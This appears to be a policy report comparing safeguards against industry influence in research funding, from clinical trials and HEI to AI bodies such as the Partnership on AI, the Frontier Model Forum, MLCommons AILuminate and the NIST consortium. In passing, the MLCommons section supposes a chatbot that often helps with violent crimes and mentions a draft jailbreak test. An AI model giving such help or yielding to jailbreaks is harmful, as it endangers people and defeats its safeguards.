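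Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that companies were much more likely than universities and other non-government sponsors to post clinical trial results by the American deadline. Of the 4,209 trials they studied, 41% had met the deadline and 64% had reported results at any point. Regulators can delay a company's product, but at the time nobody had fined a university for reporting late.

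Editors' rules on access to data have had less effect. Since 2001, editors of the leading journals have asked authors to confirm that they had full access to the data, but some of the academics in Rasmussen's survey had vouched for data they could not see. Most company trials carry a statement that the researchers will not share their data, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a report of workshop talks.

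In 2005, *JAMA* adopted a stricter rule, requiring a second analysis by an independent academic for any trial that a company's own statisticians had analysed. Elizabeth Wager and colleagues later found that *JAMA* published fewer company-funded trials after the rule took effect, with no similar fall at its main competitors. Companies apparently took their papers elsewhere, and *JAMA* eventually dropped the rule. A single journal can do little if its rivals accept the same papers on easier terms.

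### Research that nobody owns

Some consortia reduce the conflict by giving up ownership of the results. The Structural Genomics Consortium works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that might be drug targets. Drug companies, governments and charities pay for it, and university scientists do the work. They put each structure in a public database without patenting it, so sponsors and their rivals get it at the same time. The consortium has released more than a thousand structures.

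A company gains little by pressing for a flattering result here, because the shape of a protein doesn't show whether the company's drug works. The company can't benefit from delay either. Sponsors still influence the agenda by nominating proteins for a shared list, which the consortium keeps confidential. In a 2015 study, Markus Perkmann and Henri Schildt found that this confidentiality encouraged firms to take part because competitors could not see what each one wanted. It also makes it hard for the public to tell whose priorities the work serves.

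The arrangement suits work on tools and basic facts but would not suit product tests, where the funder cares a great deal about the result.

Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative gave companies a larger role. The European Commission and the drug industry's trade association founded it in 2008 and together committed more than €5 billion up to 2020. Public money went mainly to universities and small firms, while the large companies contributed mostly staff time and materials. The companies took a leading part in setting the topics, and the partners in each project negotiated who would own the results.

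Academics and campaigners criticised both arrangements. In 2010 the League of European Research Universities complained that the ownership rules favoured the companies. In 2020 the campaign groups Global Health Advocates and Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the industry had turned down a 2017 Commission proposal for work on preparing for epidemics. Their report, published during the Covid-19 pandemic, drew wide attention.

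The initiative did fund research on Ebola and antibiotic resistance, neither of which promised large profits, so the companies did not simply refuse unprofitable work. But public money was spent on priorities that the public's representatives could not set alone. Matching a company's contribution with public funds, as HEI does, protects a programme only if the company doesn't also choose the research topics.

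### What universities can refuse

A university's most basic protection is to refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of the thyroid drug Synthroid worked as well as the brand. A journal was about to publish the paper when the researcher withdrew it, because the contract gave the company final approval. It came out in 1997, about two years late. When the university later had a dispute with the company Immune Response over an AIDS vaccine, its contract allowed publication.

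The University of California bans contracts that give a funder control over publication, but a speaker told the National Academies workshop that not every university does. The usual compromise lets a sponsor read a draft and ask for a short delay. As the energy contracts showed, this protects only publication, the last stage of research.

Some universities refuse certain funders, most often tobacco companies. Opponents argue that such bans restrict academic freedom and punish honest researchers. In 2007, the University of California's regents rejected a ban on tobacco money but required a special scientific review of each proposal for tobacco funding.

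In 2022, Princeton cut ties with 90 fossil fuel companies, including ExxonMobil. The trustees singled out companies active in coal for power stations and in tar sands, the most polluting parts of the industry. These criteria allowed BP to keep sponsoring Princeton's climate programme, so the industry still funded research on the subject where its influence mattered most. Princeton also announced a fund for energy research to replace some of the money it would lose. When a university bans a funder without replacing the money, the researchers who lose their grants bear the cost.

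Universities have also tried to hide the sponsor from the researcher. One hospital set up a central fund that companies paid into and doctors applied to, but it then told the doctors who the donor was and had them write thank-you notes. Lisa Bero, who studies industry funding, saw two institutions try pooled funds, but the companies withdrew, presumably because they would get neither credit nor influence. This suggests that companies are paying partly for a connection to the researchers.

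### Why disclosure is not enough

Disclosure is the most common rule because it requires little and lets everyone carry on. But readers don't know how to use it. To correct for a company's funding, they would need to know how far the money had shifted the study's conclusion. Sunita Sah of Cornell University told the National Academies workshop that people ignore disclosures or adjust for them inconsistently. Busy readers can take a disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the author more. Others trust the adviser less but follow the advice anyway, because ignoring it would look like an accusation.

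Disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their payment was secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. They seem to have felt freer to exaggerate after warning the guessers. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the exaggeration.

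Sah's own research found that the effect of disclosure depends on the profession. Disclosure made advice worse in a financial setting, where people expect advisers to look after themselves, but better in a medical one, where it reminded advisers to put patients first. It also led some advisers to turn down conflicts of interest so that they could declare none. Disclosure therefore works better by changing what experts accept than by warning readers. It can't work when researchers don't disclose, and most of the social media researchers with industry ties did not.

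The International Agency for Research on Cancer, the part of the World Health Organization that decides whether substances cause cancer, goes further and does not let experts with conflicts of interest write its conclusions. If such an expert has knowledge that nobody else can supply, the agency invites them as a specialist, who can answer questions but cannot draft text that interprets the cancer data. Its staff also check experts' declarations by telephone and online. They once found that an expert on hormonal contraceptives who had declared no conflict had appeared at what were essentially marketing meetings for such a contraceptive.

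Companies have tried to get around these rules. Vincent Cogliano, who worked on the programme, described a conference that interested parties held a few weeks before a review and that four or five of the chosen experts attended. He had also seen a letter offering to pay an expert's fee as a travel refund so that the expert need not declare it. Sometimes new analyses of old studies, with more reassuring results, appeared a week before the agency's experts met. HEI also reanalysed old data, from the Six Cities study, but it announced the plan in advance, and neither side's scientists did the work.

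### Conditions that have held up

- The funders should want different things, and none should pay for nearly all the work. HEI's report on the Six Cities study contained unwelcome findings for both the vehicle makers and the EPA.
- A firewall should cover the choice of projects as well as the review of results. HEI's sponsors help to set its priorities, but its committees pick the studies. In Europe's medicines initiative, the companies helped to choose the subjects, and critics could point to important ones that they had turned down.
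- The contract should guarantee publication after a short delay. A sponsor with final approval held up the Synthroid paper for about two years, whereas the researchers who tested the AIDS vaccine published despite their sponsor's objections.
- Independent researchers should be able to examine the original data. Krewski's team could audit the Harvard records, while the academics who used Facebook's link data learned of a serious error only because the company had published conflicting figures.
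- Researchers should register their plans in advance, and someone should check the results against them. Reporting of unsuccessful antidepressant trials improved after registration became normal, but the Oxford team found undisclosed changes in most of the trials it checked.
- Researchers should be able to leave without losing their livelihoods. Princeton set up a fund to replace some of the money it refused, whereas about 150 people at Berkeley's biofuel institute stood to lose their jobs when BP cut its payments.

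## How do the AI consortia's own rules compare?

None of the AI bodies meets all six conditions, though the Partnership on AI comes closest on funding. The Frontier Model Forum's research fund lost its outside administrator in 2025, and MLCommons bans people from publishing most results from its safety benchmark. NIST, a government agency, controls what members say about its consortium. Plans for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are still too vague to judge.

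A body marked "unknown" in this table may have a good rule that it has not published, so the entry is not a criticism.

| Condition | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund | MLCommons | NIST AI Consortium | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders want different things, and none pays for nearly everything | Mostly. Companies supplied 53% of its 2025 revenue and philanthropy 47%. | Partly. Companies fund the Forum, but philanthropists also gave to the Fund. | Partly. Members fund it, and many of them are rivals. | Partly. A public agency runs it, and members bring expertise, data or models. | Unlikely. Demis Hassabis, who proposed such a body, expected mostly industry money. |
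| A firewall covers the choice of projects and the review of results | Partly. Directors approve the general plan but do not decide what projects find. | Weak. The Forum itself has managed the Fund since 2025. | Partly. AI companies' staff help to design the test, but outside firms write the prompts. | Unknown. NIST's FAQs do not cover who settles a dispute in a task group. | Unknown. Press reports do not describe one. |
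| Researchers have a right to publish | Unknown. Its governance page has no rule for contributors who disagree. | Unknown. The Fund's 2025 grant announcement does not mention one. | No. It bans the publication of unofficial AILuminate results. | No for statements about the consortium. Unknown for research, which the FAQs do not cover. | Unknown. Press reports do not mention whether audits would be public. |
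| Outsiders can examine the data | Rarely relevant. It mostly writes guidance. | Unknown. The 2025 announcement has no rule on sharing data. | No. The official prompts and grading models are secret. | Unknown. NIST has not shared records of the group's meetings. | Unknown. Press reports do not cover access. |
| Plans are on record, and someone checks them | Unknown. Its governance page does not cover study plans. | Unknown. The 2025 announcement gives only project titles. | Partly. The hazards and grading scale are public, but companies can practise first. | Unknown. The FAQs give only the task groups' subjects. | Unknown. Its testing rules do not exist yet. |
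| Researchers can leave without losing their livelihoods | Probably. Partners have other employers and funders. | Partly. A grantee who falls out with the Forum could lose the next grant. | Yes. Professors join free and keep their university jobs. | Yes. Members get no federal money under these agreements. | Unknown. Press reports mention no academic posts. |

### Academics on the Partnership on AI's board

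The Partnership's bylaws split its board equally between companies and non-profits. Universities count as non-profits, so academics are not guaranteed a seat. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a roster from before August 2025, lists 18 directors. Nine worked for companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Of the other nine, only three worked at universities: William Covington of the University of Washington, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown.

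Covington's term ended in August 2025, and Partnership on AI appointed three new directors, none of them from a university. If no other seats changed, two of the 18 directors were then academics, or one in nine, while about one in six partners is a university or part of one. Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, an older roster, lists two academics out of 13. In 2026, it announced a chair from the BBC and two vice-chairs, one from the bank Capital One and one from the non-profit sector.

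With equal numbers, the company directors could block any proposal that needs a majority, but they could not pass one alone. BP had the same power at Berkeley's biofuel institute, where it held four of the eight votes. The Partnership on AI is in a better position because its company directors work for competing firms that will often disagree. They also have less to decide, since under its published rules directors approve the overall research framework but do not settle the substance or outcome of any project.

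The Health Effects Institute similarly keeps its directors out of individual projects, but independent committees choose its studies, whereas the Partnership's SAIGE Council can only advise. Keeping directors out of individual projects does not help much if the framework they approve leaves out an awkward subject.

The Partnership's main financial safeguard is to treat companies' primary funding as general support. A company cannot earmark its annual contribution for a particular programme, so it cannot use that money to commission a favourable report, but it can still stop paying. With 47% of its revenue from philanthropy, the Partnership could probably survive losing one or two companies, but not all of them without severe cuts.

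At least one gift was for a named purpose. Partnership on AI announced that Microsoft had given the founding support for a fund behind the SAIGE Council, which is meant to protect the Partnership's independence. The gift may not break the rule, which covers only "primary" corporate funding, and there is no sign that it has affected the council's advice. But a foundation would have been a better first donor.

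### The AI Safety Fund without its outside manager

Member companies openly run the Frontier Model Forum. Their representatives make up its operating board, and their fees fund it. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, whereas the Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity. The Forum says it does not lobby. Its lack of academic directors is not a great problem, because readers of its reports can easily tell whose views they are getting.

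It matters more for the AI Safety Fund, because the Fund pays for research that the Frontier Model Forum describes as independent. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the Fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies therefore gained control of the Fund, although they did not remove Meridian to get it.

When Meridian managed the Fund, a grant officer could back a study that embarrassed OpenAI or Google without working for a body those companies oversaw. The Fund's managers now work for the Forum, which those companies oversee. If a grantee finds a serious flaw in a member's model and then applies for more money, the Forum may treat the application fairly, but the applicant and the manager both know who sits on its board. An applicant might choose a less sensitive topic without being asked.

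There is no evidence that the companies have interfered. The change also came during the second round. The Fund invited proposals in late 2024, under Meridian, and the Frontier Model Forum announced the 11 winners in December 2025. The Forum said it had chosen them from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but it did not name the reviewers or say whether company staff were among them, so it is unclear whether Meridian or the Forum made the decisions.

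Mixed funding protects research from industry influence only if the other funders have some power, as the EPA does when it helps choose the Health Effects Institute's board. The Forum has not described any such role for the Fund's philanthropic donors, who include the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies.

The weakness will matter most for the remaining money. The Forum plans to spend it on urgent bottlenecks, and by deciding what counts as a bottleneck, it will set much of the agenda. If it also picks the researchers, neither decision will be independent of the Forum. It could easily fix this by appointing a panel of outside scientists and publishing their names. Even the tobacco companies' council had academics rate its proposals. The Forum could also give the money to a public body, such as the British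 institute that selects grantees for the Alignment Project, which receives money from OpenAI.

### Who decides at MLCommons

According to Ghosh and colleagues, the MLCommons board balances academia, small companies and large ones. The balance is unequal, and only one of the four seats up for election in 2024 was academic. Kanter (2024) reported in *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* that Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard kept that seat, while employees of Nvidia, Intel and the small firm Myrtle.AI kept the others. Still, MLCommons reserves a seat for academics, which the Partnership's bylaws do not.

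The same elections filled 19 working group chair posts. Twelve went to company employees, four to people listed as individuals, and one each to a national laboratory, a cancer institute and a university professor, Gennady Pekhimenko of Toronto. Peter Mattson of Google was the only chair listed for the AI safety group, although the AILuminate paper later named two professors as chairs alongside him.

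Companies whose products MLCommons tests can vote in the organisation, but charities cannot. A consumer group could therefore pay the full fee and still have less formal power than a chatbot company whose products it was worried about.

Voting rights may matter less for AILuminate itself, because its working group made the design decisions by consensus. Engineers from Google, Meta and Microsoft and academics from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven took part, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Consensus gives any determined objector, professor or company engineer, something close to a veto. A chatbot's grade comes from hidden prompts and a formula, so a company's best chance to influence it is earlier, when the group decides what counts as a hazard and how strict the scale should be.

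MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* answers a question about conflicts of interest by pointing to the directors' legal duty to the organisation, the open process and the outside suppliers of prompts, which are all real safeguards. Its claim that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat is less convincing, because Meta's customised entry in Chatbot Arena suggests that a short-term incentive can be enough. The answer does not mention any rule requiring staff of a tested company to step aside, or say who gives final approval to a release.

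Companies also helped choose what MLCommons tested. For the first full version, MLCommons selected the developers of greatest public interest and worked with each to choose one advanced model and one cheaper model. It also offered its sponsors the option to appear in the public results. This is reasonable for a launch, when a benchmark needs well-known products, but an independent evaluator would choose the models without the developers. MLCommons says that official results "can be published", which leaves open whether a company may keep a bad grade private.

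The rules on publishing are the biggest problem for academics. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, including results from the practice tests and even the demonstration set, which anyone can download. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks. So a professor who ran the practice prompts on a popular chatbot and found that it often helped with violent crimes would break the rules by publishing the score.

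MLCommons has a good reason to restrict companies, which could train a model on the practice prompts and then advertise the score. That reason does not apply to a scientist who reports a bad score and labels it unofficial, but the guidelines make no exception for research. It is doubtful how far MLCommons could enforce them against a scientist, though a cautious university lawyer might still advise following them.

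While a benchmark is still in development, MLCommons mainly tests open models and removes their names from its reports. It did this in a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. The policy makes sense for a while because a faulty early test could unfairly damage a product's reputation. But until the test is finished, customers can't use it to learn which chatbots are easiest to jailbreak.

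### What members of the NIST consortium may say

NIST has the tightest speech rules of these bodies. Its 2026 agreement gives each member one paragraph to use in public, in which the member states that it is collaborating with NIST on a new science of measuring AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, and that NIST endorses no product or service. NIST says "Any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" against members who make them. Members may repost NIST's announcements, and should send NIST drafts of any opinion pieces for staff to review and clear.

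NIST's FAQs do not explain the rule, but the required paragraph suggests a reason. Companies would like to advertise a link with the national measurement agency, and customers could easily mistake membership for a safety certificate. The rule appeared in an answer to a question about LinkedIn posts, which fits this explanation. The rule also stops members from using one another's names for credibility. The AI Alliance had no such rule at its launch, when 17 universities praised it in their own words.

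The same rule also restricts criticism of the consortium. The limits apply to statements about the consortium, so on a plain reading a university can still publish its AI research and criticise a company's chatbot without asking anyone. But it cannot freely report that a task group ignored good evidence, or that companies weakened a draft standard. When Access Now left the Partnership on AI, it explained its reasons in a public letter. A university leaving NIST's consortium would probably have to get a similar letter cleared by the agency it was criticising, at least while the agreement was in force.

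FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from NIST what the academics contributed, and the academics may not disclose it either.

The FAQs do not make clear which people the rule binds. The university is the member, but the rule most obviously affects the individuals named in its agreement. A law professor at the same university who is not involved in the consortium does not normally speak for the university, and should be free to criticise the consortium. A university would be wise to get a written answer before signing.

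Because this limit comes from a government, it is subject to the First Amendment, which does not stop a private consortium from asking its members to keep quiet. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight HIV to adopt the government's position on prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was paying for. By that reasoning, NIST has more right to control what members say in the consortium's name than what a professor says about it. But members accept the terms voluntarily, and a court might see the case differently. Few universities would want to sue, since the federal government is the largest funder of American academic research.

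NIST has one rule that protects academics. The agency selects qualified applicants "on a first-come, first-served basis", so it has less room than a company does to favour researchers whose views it likes.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The self-regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 was still a plan in September 2026, and Stan noted that reports had not described its enforcement powers. FINRA, the model for the plan, can fine brokers and expel them from the industry. If the new body lacks similar powers, a company could ignore its standards and risk only its reputation.

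The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need top engineers and a great deal of computing power. This is reasonable, since universities and public agencies struggle to pay for either. But the Health Effects Institute balanced industry's money with a regulator's, and a body with no government involvement has no obvious counterweight to industry funding.

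The working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. The keywords of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who has directed Stanford's Hoover Institution; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Being listed as a keyword does not show that someone is a candidate or adviser, or has agreed to anything. Even if Rice had a role, her Stanford connection would not give universities a vote.

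These reports describe no formal role for academics. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" and says the dispute is about who writes the rules and who may take part. Cohere competes with those developers, so he has a stake in the answers, but universities also have reason to ask these questions.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the White House accord as a path towards self-regulation but warns that other questions remain open. Outsiders would matter most in certifying the auditors that the accord requires, because the authority's founders will hire those auditors themselves. A certification committee with a majority of academics and other outsiders, none of them paid by the companies under audit, would reduce that conflict of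 interest. The founders could write such a committee into the authority's charter before it opens, while universities can still withhold their support.
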